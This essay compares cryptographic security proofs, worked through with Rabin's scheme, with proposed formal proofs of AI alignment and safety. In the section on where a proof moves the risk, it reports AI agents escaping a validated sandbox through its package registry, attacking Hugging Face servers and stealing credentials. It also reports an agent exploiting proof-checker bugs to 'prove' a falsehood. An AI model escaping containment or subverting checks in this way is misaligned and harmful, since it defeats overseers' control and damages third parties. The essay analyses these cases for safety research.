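# What flawed cryptographic proofs teach about relying on proofs of AI alignment

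## How a cryptographic security proof works

A security proof is a mathematical argument that breaking a cryptographic system, in a defined sense, is at least as hard as solving a stated mathematical problem. Cryptographers have published such proofs since 1979 for encryption, digital signatures and much else that protects payments and messages on the internet. Attackers later broke a fair number of the systems that had proofs, and cryptographers still disagree about how much safer the proofs have made their field. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, are interested in this record because some of them hope to prove things about AI systems too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on alignment, made the comparison in 2013 in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security,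 Safety, and Friendliness*, which opens with a proof that the computer scientist Michael Rabin published in 1979. Rabin's proof is a good first example because it is about two pages long and uses numbers small enough to check by hand.

For most of history, people considered a cipher secure until somebody broke it, and by then it could be too late for its users. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed with a working system, RSA, in 1978. Rabin's *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (1979) introduced a close relative of RSA with a proof of its security. During the 1980s cryptographers developed this kind of proof into a general method.

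### The parts of a proof

A proof first needs an exact description of how the system makes keys, encrypts and decrypts. These are mathematical procedures, distinct from any program or chip that carries them out.

The next step is the security definition, which formally states what the attacker may do and what counts as a break. *What Does Provable Security Mean for Cryptographic Schemes?*, a commentary in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, calls this the most important step. Cryptographers usually write the definition as a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the private key. The attacker's goal might be to recover a whole message from its ciphertext (the encrypted form). A system that prevents this is "one-way", which is a weak property because the system could still reveal half of every message. Semantic security is much stronger because it prevents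 the attacker from learning even one bit of information about the message from the ciphertext.

The definition also specifies what the attacker can do. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can encrypt any message, as anybody can when the encryption key is public. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can also get the decryption of any ciphertext except the one under attack. Some real systems give attackers this sort of help. If a server returns "invalid message" for some ciphertexts and not for others, the sender learns something about their contents.

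Different goals and means can give definitions that are not equivalent. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) compares six definitions, formed by combining two goals with three kinds of attack. The goals are privacy and non-malleability, which means that an attacker cannot turn one ciphertext into another whose message has a known relation to the original. For each pair of definitions, the paper proves either that every system meeting the first also meets the second, or that some system meets the first but not the second, provided any system meets the first at all. Calling a system "provably secure" is therefore meaningful only if the definition is named.

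The hardness assumption is the unproved belief that nobody can solve a given mathematical problem efficiently. Factoring is the classic example. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product in a useful amount of time. "Efficiently" normally means in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

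The reduction ties these together. It is a procedure that turns any successful attack into a solution of the hard problem. Given an efficient attack, the reduction uses it as a subroutine in an efficient program that solves the hard problem. If no such program can exist, then neither can the attack. The direction is easy to get backwards. When the hard problem is factoring, the reduction has to show that someone who can break the system can also factor. It is usually obvious that someone who can factor can also break the system, but this doesn't show that the system is secure.

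### Rabin's scheme in small numbers

If the private key is the pair of primes 7 and 11, the public key is their product, n = 77. A real key would be hundreds of digits long. The sender encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by 77. For the message 10, the square is 100 and the remainder is 23. Rabin's function is slightly more general, x(x + b) mod n for some published number b. Squaring is the case b = 0, and completing the square turns every other case into that one.

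Decrypting 23 means finding a square root of 23 modulo 77. Anyone who knows the primes 7 and 11 can do this by working modulo each one separately. Dividing 23 by 7 leaves 2, whose square roots modulo 7 are 3 and 4. Dividing 23 by 11 leaves 1, whose square roots modulo 11 are 1 and 10. Large primes don't require trial and error. If a prime p leaves 3 when divided by 4, as both 7 and 11 do, raising the ciphertext to the power (p + 1)/4 modulo p gives a square root. For p = 7 the power is 2, and 2² = 4 is one of the two roots above.

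Two choices modulo 7 and two modulo 11 combine into four square roots. The last column of the table gives the greatest common divisor (gcd) of 77 and the difference between each root and 10.

| Square root of 23 | Remainder mod 7 | Remainder mod 11 | gcd(root − 10, 77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 77 |
| 67 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 45 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 32 | 4 | 10 | 11 |

Now suppose that someone who does not know the primes has a device that finds square roots modulo 77. Given any number that has a root, it returns one of the roots, and nobody needs to know how it works. To factor 77, the person picks a random number, say r = 10, squares it to get 23 modulo 77, and gives the device 23 but not 10. Suppose the device returns 45. Both 45² and 10² leave remainder 23 when divided by 77, so their difference is a multiple of 77 (2025 − 100 = 1925 = 25 × 77). That difference also equals (45 − 10)(45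 + 10), or 35 × 55. Since 77 divides this product but neither 35 nor 55, one of its primes must divide 35 and the other must divide 55. Euclid's algorithm, which is fast even for enormous numbers, finds the first of these primes by computing gcd(35, 77) = 7.

An answer of 32 also works and gives 11. The answers 10 and 67 don't reveal a factor, because 10 is the original number and 67 is −10 modulo 77. If either comes back, the procedure starts again with a new random number.

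The device cannot be built, deliberately or by accident, so that it always returns a useless root, because it receives only the number 23. All four roots square to 23, and the person who picked r was equally likely to have started from any of them. Whichever root the device returns therefore has exactly a one-half chance of helping. The probability that twenty attempts all fail is less than one in a million.

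By Rabin's Theorem 1, if the device needs F(n) steps to find a root, then factoring n takes an expected 2F(n) + 2 log₂ n steps. For a 2,048-bit key, the second term is about 4,000 steps, which is negligible, so factoring takes roughly twice as much work as decrypting with the device. Many later reductions are far less efficient. If turning an attack into a solution multiplies the work by a trillion, the theorem rules out only attacks a trillion times faster than solving the hard problem, and users need longer keys to get the same assurance.

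Theorem 2 deals with a device that works only sometimes. If it finds roots for one number in a thousand, the same procedure still factors n in about 2,000 × F(n) steps, by trying random numbers and giving up on any that take too long, until one succeeds. Rabin thought this result had great practical significance because the same function can sign documents. A forger who could sign one message in a hundred would have a computer try payment instructions until it found one it could sign. A system that is hard to break on average may still let someone forge one percent of messages easily, but Theorem 2 rules this out for Rabin's system if factoring is hard.

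### What the theorem leaves open

RSA had no such theorem and still has none. Anyone who can factor the key can break RSA, but as Rabin pointed out at the time, there may be another way to decrypt without finding the factors. RSA became the standard anyway, and Rabin's scheme appears mostly in textbooks.

The theorem does not show that factoring is hard. Nobody has proved that, and for almost every problem useful to cryptographers, nobody knows how to prove hardness outright. Mathematicians can prove how fast a given method runs, which gives an upper bound on the problem's difficulty but no lower bound. In November 2026 Cogentic, an AI system at Google, proved a result of this kind. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, gives the new bound for factoring as L(1/3), compared with L(1/2) for the best earlier one, from 1992. In this notation L(0) is polynomial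 time and L(1) is exponential. According to an industry expert cited in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), the proof establishes the speed of the number field sieve, a method already in use, so it did not make factoring any faster in practice.

The case for the assumption is therefore empirical. Many capable people have tried to factor quickly, and none has succeeded. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer used the company's AI model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number, but Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes this to coordinating computing capacity, not to a new algorithm. Today's 2,048-bit keys have 617 digits. Old 1,024-bit keys, with about 309 digits, are more vulnerable. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents found two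 ways to make attacks on these keys cheaper, but that the longer keys remain secure. These results all concern ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer would factor in polynomial time with a known algorithm, but nobody has built one.

A hardness assumption can also fail without the people who depend on it noticing. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency and two other federal offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The NSA said it saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses that lie in the underlying mathematics "and have always existed". Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or made clear whether the findings weaken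 the assumptions or destroy them, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects guesses about which systems are affected. Two of the better-informed guesses point to 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used and rely on a different problem from factoring, though the head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that RSA is affected too.

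If the elliptic-curve guess is right, every correct reduction from that problem remains a correct theorem, but it ties a system's security to a problem that has always been easier than the system's designers believed.

MIRI argued that such assumptions give the word "proof" a different meaning in cryptography than in the rest of mathematics. That seems slightly off, because Rabin's Theorem 1 is an ordinary theorem with no assumption in it. The assumption that factoring is hard is needed only to get from "decrypting is as hard as factoring" to "this system is secure", and the label "provably secure" hides that step.

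The theorem covers only the attacks that the definition describes. Rabin's result is about recovering a message picked at random. If an eavesdropper already knows the message is either 10 or 12, they can square both to get 23 and 67, then see which matches the ciphertext. This requires no factoring and doesn't contradict the proof. Squaring is one-way if factoring is hard, but it is not semantically secure, because the same message always produces the same ciphertext. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who can get chosen ciphertexts decrypted.

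Even a small repair to the system can make the theorem no longer apply. Decryption gives the rightful receiver four possible messages, so a sender might mark every genuine message with a fixed pattern of digits to show which one is right. An attack on this marked system might work only on messages with the pattern. Someone trying to factor with it would pick a random r and run the attack on r squared. If r has the pattern, the attack returns r, which is useless. If r lacks the pattern, the other three roots almost always lack it too, and the attack returns nothing. The reduction therefore no longer yields a factor in a reasonable time. The marked system may still be safe, but Rabin's proof no longer supports that conclusion.

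A scheme with a correct proof can still be insecure in practice. ElGamal encryption, a public-key system with a well-known proof of semantic security against chosen-plaintext attack, is part of the OpenPGP standard for encrypted email. *What Does Provable Security Mean for Cryptographic Schemes?* describes two attacks on ElGamal as used in OpenPGP, neither of which showed the proof to be wrong. In the first, the standard's text could be read in several incompatible ways, and programs that followed different readings became vulnerable when they exchanged messages. The second recovered the decryption key from a side channel, meaning information that leaks through the computer's physical behaviour, such as its timing or memory use.

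### Four places where a proof can fail

Anything that a proof depends on but does not establish is a premise of it. MIRI's essay grouped the troubles of security proofs under three headings and put side channels together with incomplete definitions. It is better to keep those two apart, because a careful reader can find a bad definition on the page, whereas finding a side channel takes somebody who examines the running machine. Counting mistakes in the proof itself, that makes four places to look:

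1. The security definition may be wrong, so that an attacker can do real harm without doing anything that the definition counts as a break.
2. The model may omit a channel that the real system has, such as the electric power a chip draws while it decrypts.
3. The hardness assumption may be false, in which case the reduction leads to a problem that somebody can solve.
4. The reasoning may contain a mistake, so that the reduction does not in fact turn every attack into a solution.

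## What a proof about an AI system could claim

Rabin's theorem concerns one mathematical function, and its claim fits in a sentence: anyone who can decrypt can also factor the key. An alignment proof is any formal argument that an AI system will behave as intended or stay within stated limits of harm. The first step in judging one is to state its claim just as plainly. This takes care because "the AI system" can mean the trained neural network, the network together with the world it acts on, the software and hardware around it, or a single action that it proposes. Researchers have worked on proofs about all four, but a proof about one usually leaves the others unproven.

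Nobody has proved that a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, is aligned. The nearest prospect is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes even a safety case as an "aspirational north star". Existing theorems concern much smaller networks or ordinary software, and the more ambitious proposals are still plans.

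### The trained network

The most direct claim would be about a network's weights, the numbers set by training. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) has the best worked example. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer was deliberately tiny, with a single layer and about 8,300 weights, whereas large language models have billions. The group trained 151 of these transformers from different random starting points, and on average they gave the right answer for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

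The theorems give a lower bound on how often the model, with these exact weights, is right on inputs drawn uniformly at random. One way to prove such a bound is to run the model on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million) and count the correct answers. This proof is valid and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations (140 trillion), and each extra number in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible inputs of just four tokens.

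To find shorter proofs, the researchers worked out how the models do the task, a kind of reverse engineering called mechanistic interpretability. They found that a model gives any number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so the largest number gets most of the attention, and the model then copies it to the output.

That structure allows a shortcut. A proof can cover the input 5, 12, 40, 9 by showing that the model is right on the inputs that end in 9, have 40 as their largest number and otherwise contain at most one of 5 and 12. These simpler inputs contain at most three distinct numbers, so there are far fewer of them. The proof needs about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. Replacing parts of the model with simple approximations reduces the work to about 2²¹ operations but lowers the best guarantee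 to 70.2%.

The guarantee drops even though the models are no worse, because a valid proof has to allow for the worst case. If the explanation of the model leaves out anything, however small, the proof must hold even if the omitted part is as damaging as it could be. When several approximated matrices are multiplied together and nobody knows how their errors combine, the worst case can be orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee becomes useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If they are right, there may be no short proof either.

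Even the 95.3% guarantee is an average. It allows about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and someone could deliberately choose those inputs. Rabin's second theorem closes this kind of gap for forged signatures, but the compact proofs include no equivalent result.

Progress since 2024 has been more in method than in scale. Gross and colleagues had to write each proof strategy by hand for one type of model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), of which Gross is a corresponding author, outlines how to construct a proof automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in all of a model's layers with one shared list of features. The method bounds the error after each layer by multiplying the previous bound by a factor for how much that layer can amplify errors, then adding any new error from that layer. Three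 layers that could each amplify errors tenfold would multiply the bound on an early error by a thousand. The main experiments used a story-writing model with 33 million weights. The bound is informative within some single layers, but for a full model it is still vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

Other researchers have proved much weaker claims about larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million weights. Each certificate covers a single input and guarantees that an attention head, a component that selects which words to draw information from, will keep attending most to the same word when the numbers that encode the input change very slightly. Earlier researchers had labelled two of the heads as detectors of repeated words. On 60 test sentences with a repeated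 name, and with the smallest changes tried, the certificate held on all 60 sentences for one of these heads and on one sentence for the other.

The finding about the two heads is real, but it covers a narrow range of changes. Changes two to four times larger still amount to only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word. On a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights, each sample took about 2,700 seconds. For claims that span several layers, the method also relies on an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and enlarged by a safety factor, which is weaker than a proven bound. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) is more theoretical. It relates transformers to weighted automata, simple abstract machines that assign numbers to strings of symbols, because computer scientists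 already have tools for verifying such machines.

Some advocates of more formal proof in AI safety doubt that this is worth pursuing. One specialist in formal methods for AI security regards the 2024 result as roughly negative and considers proving things about the learned network a nonstarter, because proofs that take this much work for a toy model would be infeasible for a real transformer. Results since then mostly support that judgment for frontier models. Researchers still working on the approach have made some progress. *Interactions between crosscoder features* penalised interactions between features during training, which directly addresses one source of the error. This raised the share of a layer's performance that is preserved when only one dominant feature per neuron is kept from about 10% to 60%. AI systems could also take over writing the proofs, though that won't help where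 no short proof exists.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the more general argument that checking systems against formal specifications quickly becomes computationally hard, which limits the prospects for any all-purpose procedure that certifies alignment in open-ended use. This argument doesn't rule out proofs of narrower properties.

### The system in its environment

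Whether an AI's output does harm depends on what happens after the AI produces it, and a theorem about inputs and outputs alone doesn't cover that. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) aims for a guarantee that does. The position paper, co-written by AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, defines a family of approaches and does not report a finished system. Under its Definition 3.1, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a specification and a verifier.

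The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. Given the current state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI then observes. It returns a set because designers cannot justify a probability for every uncertain event. For example, a pedestrian near a self-driving car might wait at the kerb or step out. The model can include both behaviours without assigning a probability to either, and the verifier then has to show that the car stays safe in both cases.

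Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by type. Black-box simulators that learn from data are at the bottom, causal models that human experts have audited are higher, and models proven to faithfully simplify the laws of physics are at the top. Under the definition, the world model should include all future effects relevant to safety, and err on the side of caution where feasible. People disagree about whether anyone could build a world model accurate enough for a general-purpose AI.

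The specification states which effects are acceptable. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a rule the AI uses to choose its actions. For a car, the number might be the probability of completing a trip without a collision. Engineers routinely write specifications for such limited properties, but "never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise. Under the definition, the specification should also encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

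The verifier computes or bounds the specification's number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. The strongest result is a formal proof that the system always meets the specification, relative to the world model. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The definition also accepts an estimate that would converge on a correct bound as computing time grows without limit. With only this last form, nobody can tell how far off the estimate is when the computation stops. The paper gives methods that converge only in the limit a 6 or 7 on a scale that ends at 10, and strong guarantees need at least an 8. Since all three forms can qualify a system as "guaranteed safe", a reader has to find out which one it has.

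All of these guarantees depend on the world model, and the paper gives a formula for how the model's errors add up. Suppose a proof shows that the system meets its specification for n steps if the world model is right, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it.

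A guarantee that holds only within a model can still be more useful than training alone. *Formal Raising* (2026) points out that a training objective can strongly discourage a behaviour and still leave some chance that it occurs, whereas a formal invariant rules it out within the modelled system.

The paper's example of a self-driving car shows how these parts might work together. The specification is a rulebook that ranks some rules above others, and the world model covers road layouts, weather and other road users. Monitors in the car check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If an assumption fails, a backup system takes over that has fewer rules to satisfy and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

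This approach does not require anyone to understand the neural network. The verifier can check each output before it takes effect and block any that it cannot show to be safe. This avoids the obstacle that Gross and colleagues ran into, but it makes the safety of the whole system depend on the verifier.

### The software and hardware around the AI

A gate is of little use if an AI can break into the computer that runs it. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending proof to the surrounding code and machines. Their basic component is proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. Special hardware would run only such programs. Secure chips in devices such as drones and DNA synthesisers would enforce "provable contracts" by checking for compliance before the device acts.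 "Meta-contracts" would govern how people can change the rules, for instance by a vote.

Suppose a terrorist group wants an AI to design and release a virus. Under this scheme, without a proof that the virus was safe for humans, the design software would not produce it, the DNA synthesiser would not make it, and the drones would not fly. The group would have to defeat all three safeguards.

AI systems could write both the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker, which verifies a formal proof step by step. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A checker for Metamath, a widely used formal language, takes about 300 lines of Python.

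Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy in this way will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of language models look too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, other tools would convert these into ordinary code, and the theorem would be about that code. This conversion is probably the least certain part of the plan, judging by how much accuracy the compact proofs lose on a model with 8,300 weights.

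Proofs about ordinary code have come much further. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes using Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the scale of the effort. Gross and Agrawal, who were listed first on the compact-proofs paper, also co-wrote Anthropic's study. Such a theorem can protect a library against misuse by an AI, but it has no bearing on whether the AI is aligned.

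Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call provable safety the only path to controllable advanced AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable enough AI may find. This seems right, but a proof can exist without anybody being able to find it. The only proof that a system is safe may consist of running it on more inputs than any computer could ever get through.

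### A single action

A proof can also be about a single action that an AI agent is about to take, such as paying an invoice. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that agents attach a certificate to each important action, showing that it complies with a written policy. The system that receives the request to act rejects it if the certificate fails verification.

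The operator first writes the policy as a formula in logic. A compiler then translates it into an algebraic expression that equals zero exactly when the action complies. Each equation becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a company allows payments only to accounts 17 and 42, and only for the exact amount of the invoice. With p for the account, a for the amount paid and i for the amount invoiced, the policy becomes

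(p − 17)² × (p − 42)² + (a − i)²

Paying 300 to account 42 for an invoice of 300 gives zero. Paying the same sum to account 43 gives 26² × 1² = 676, so the payment breaks the policy.

Next, the agent or a helper program produces a short cryptographic proof that the expression is zero. The certificate contains this proof, the action, the relevant public data, and identifiers for the policy, the compiler version and the approved settings of the proof system. The receiver can check the certificate without trusting the agent, inspecting it or repeating its computation. Some of the data can stay private.

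Gabbay acknowledges that the certificate doesn't show that the policy was wise, that the compiler has no bugs or that somebody managed the proof system's settings properly. It also covers only what the policy covers, so two payments can each respect a spending limit and together exceed it, unless the policy takes earlier payments into account. The paper presents the mathematics and a roadmap, and nobody has deployed such a system for AI agents yet.

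These certificates differ from proofs about where an output came from, though the two are easily confused. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. This protects users from a secretly substituted model or a tampered response, but the proof is still valid if the committed model gives harmful advice.

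### Counterparts in a security proof

The table sets the four proposals next to Rabin's scheme and gives one important premise of each proof.

| Source | What the proof is about | Definition or specification | Attacker or surroundings | Premise | Core of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabin's scheme | Squaring modulo n | Recovering a random message is a break | Attacker sees the public key and a ciphertext | Factoring is hard | Reduction from factoring |
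| Gross and colleagues | Weights of one network | Output the largest of four numbers | Uniformly random inputs | Real inputs follow the same distribution | Calculation over all cases, singly or in groups |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | The AI's rule for choosing actions | Safety specification | World model | The world model covers all relevant effects | Proof or bound from the verifier |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Code and devices | Formal requirements | Models of the hardware and the adversary | The hardware behaves like its model | Machine-checked proof |
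| Gabbay | One proposed action | Policy as a logical formula | Data about the action | The compiler and proof system are sound | Cryptographic proof that an expression is zero |

The AI proposals differ in how they treat the attacker. Gross and colleagues have no attacker, since their inputs are random. Dalrymple and colleagues put the attacker in the world model. In their example of an AI that translates programs from one language to another, that model includes what an attacker can and cannot do. Tegmark and Omohundro want to model the attacker formally, as theoretical cryptography does, but their attacker may be a superintelligent AI. An AI system might also deliberately help an attacker, a possibility cryptographers don't have to consider for an encryption scheme.

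Most of this work has no real counterpart to the reduction. Rabin's reduction relies on the assumption that factoring is hard, which many capable people have tried and failed to refute. The AI proposals mostly try to prove the desired property directly, relative to a model. They therefore rely on an unproved assumption about one particular world model or chip, which far fewer people will have tried to refute.

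Some theoretical work comes closer to the cryptographic pattern, including theorems about AI debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes to reduce alignment to generalization, a model's ability to do the right thing in cases that its training did not include. Many people already study generalization, but the paper acknowledges that there is still no general theory that relates the training objective to the true objective and yields useful guarantees.

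## The argument that alignment proofs will fail the way security proofs have

An alignment proof has premises, as a security proof does, so similar mistakes could make it fail. Luke Muehlhauser made this argument in MIRI's 2013 essay, which moves from encryption to ordinary software and then to AI. Engineers call some programs "provably safe" because they have checked the code against a formal safety specification. But nobody can be completely certain that the specification captures everything people care about, or that a long proof contains no mistake. Muehlhauser applied the same two doubts to "friendly" AI, MIRI's term for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goals are good for people. He concluded that nobody could build an AGI that was "provably friendly" in the strongest sense.

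Muehlhauser expected the specification to be harder for AI, because saying what "friendly" means takes a lot of philosophy and humans are bad at philosophy. He still wanted the proofs because they add confidence. MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because so many people heard it as a guarantee.

That conclusion is fairly modest, since it only denies certainty. Cryptography's history can also seem to support stronger conclusions, so it helps to separate three versions of the argument:

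- The logical version is that no proof establishes its own premises.
- The statistical version is that cryptography's record predicts how alignment proofs will turn out.
- The adversarial version is that a capable optimizer, such as a powerful AI system pursuing a goal, will find whatever gap the proof leaves.

### Where a proof moves the risk

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) states the logical version of the argument precisely, starting from a security breach. In July 2026, OpenAI ran AI agents on hacking tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got out through its package registry, a component for downloading software. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They ran code on dozens of its servers and collected login credentials.

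More tests could have found the escape route, but passing them could not have shown that no route existed. One working escape proves that a sandbox is unsafe, but proving it safe means covering every possible input, which tests do only if they are exhaustive. Logicians write Σ₁ for claims that some example exists and Π₁ for claims that hold in every case, provided a computer can check each case. The paper's title comes from this notation.

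A proof can cover infinitely many cases by using an invariant, a property that is true at the start, remains true after every step and rules out the bad outcome. Suppose a program starts a counter at 0 and adds 2 at each step. The counter will never show 7, because 0 is even, adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, and 7 is odd. Proofs about real software usually work the same way, but with far more complicated invariants.

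Kang and Kim then ask where the risk goes once somebody has such a proof. Their answer is that it moves to four places:

1. The verifier, which checks the proof, may accept something that is not a proof. In 2026 AI systems helped to find several bugs of this sort in the kernel of Lean, a widely used proof checker. An OpenAI agent turned one of them into two separate ways to "prove" a falsehood.
2. The theory, meaning the axioms and rules that the proof uses, may be inconsistent.
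3. The definitions may not mean what people intended. A proof that the program never does what the specification calls "escape" is worth little if the specification describes escape badly.
4. The model may not match the deployed system.

The theory itself only has to be consistent. Suppose it proves that no input makes a program misbehave, and yet some input does. Running the program on that input until it misbehaves takes finitely many steps. Any theory with basic arithmetic can reproduce those steps, so it also proves that the program misbehaves, which makes it inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so some doubt always remains. Consistency is probably the least worrying of the four items on this list, because every proof in the theory depends on it and logicians have studied it for a century.

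The July failure came from a mismatch between the model and the real system. In its tests, OpenAI treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could also make the real registry send requests to other servers. A safety proof based on the same assumption about the registry would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the same point to AI agents that make commitments. An agent's payment can be within budget according to the system's records even though the service charges an extra fee that isn't recorded there. The paper credits a 1985 work by Smith with the general principle that a proof connects a system to a model but can't connect the model to the world.

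The logical version is therefore correct, but it is easy to confuse with the claim that nobody can prove an advanced AI safe at all. That claim comes from results such as Turing's theorem that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answers one such argument with the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. That program is predictable even though no procedure can predict every program. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a related limit for any sound verifier, which comes from individual cases that contain more information than the verifier's formal system can capture. Results like these mean that some safe systems have no usable proof, but they give no reason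 to doubt a proof that already exists.

The logical version also applies to every other way of making AI safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that any strategy relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the guaranteed safe AI proposal hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because its backers must now show that the world model is accurate and the verification sound. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Kang and Kim agree that a proof moves the risk, but they think this is very useful because most of what remains in doubt is common to many proofs, so people can examine it once and reuse the result. Without a proof, each new system needs its own claim of safety,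 supported only by the tests it has passed.

### Who claims certainty

If the logical version of the argument is aimed at people who promise certainty, it applies to few people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors, denies that the approach promises "100% safety". When a critic described the aim as a failure rate of zero, Martinez Suñe similarly replied that the specification can itself allow for some probability of harm.

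Tegmark and Omohundro come closer to promising certainty. They write that the "only absolutely trustable information comes from mathematical proof" and that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. This is true of the mathematical model, but they also expect that an adversary who spends enough energy could destroy any piece of hardware, and they want devices that detect tampering and erase their secret keys.

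One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called monitoring a deployed system an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The word "guarantee" does suggest more than the proposal offers, but monitoring makes sense for anyone who thinks the proof's premises are probably true and wants to know quickly if they are not. The practical question is then how probable the premises are.

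### How much doubt remains

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to include this kind of doubt in an estimate of risk. They were thinking about catastrophes such as an accident at a particle accelerator, where an expert report may put the probability at one in a billion. The report really gives the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. No argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken, so the reader has to do that separately. For an alignment proof, the formula is:

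P(harm) = P(harm | premises hold) × P(premises hold) + P(harm | some premise fails) × P(some premise fails)

A proof can bound only the term P(harm | premises hold), which is the probability of harm if every premise is true.

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the argument would be a more likely explanation than extraordinarily bad luck.

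The next table does the same for an alignment proof with a proved bound of one in a billion. The percentages are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and a real assessment would have to justify each one.

| Premise | Nearest item in Kang and Kim's list | Illustrative doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The specification says what people meant | Definitions | 2% |
| The model omits no channel that matters | Match between model and deployed system | 5% |
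| The assumptions are true | Consistency of the theory | 1% |
| The reasoning is sound | Verifier | 0.5% |

The chance that at least one premise fails is at most the sum of these doubts, 8.5%, however the failures are related. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 8.3%. It could be as low as 5% if the other premises fail only when a channel is also missing.

The probability of harm is therefore at most about 8.5%, and it is that high only if a failed premise always leads to harm. If one in ten failed premises leads to harm, the limit is about 0.85%. If one in a thousand does, the limit is about 85 in a million, which is still 85,000 times the proved bound.

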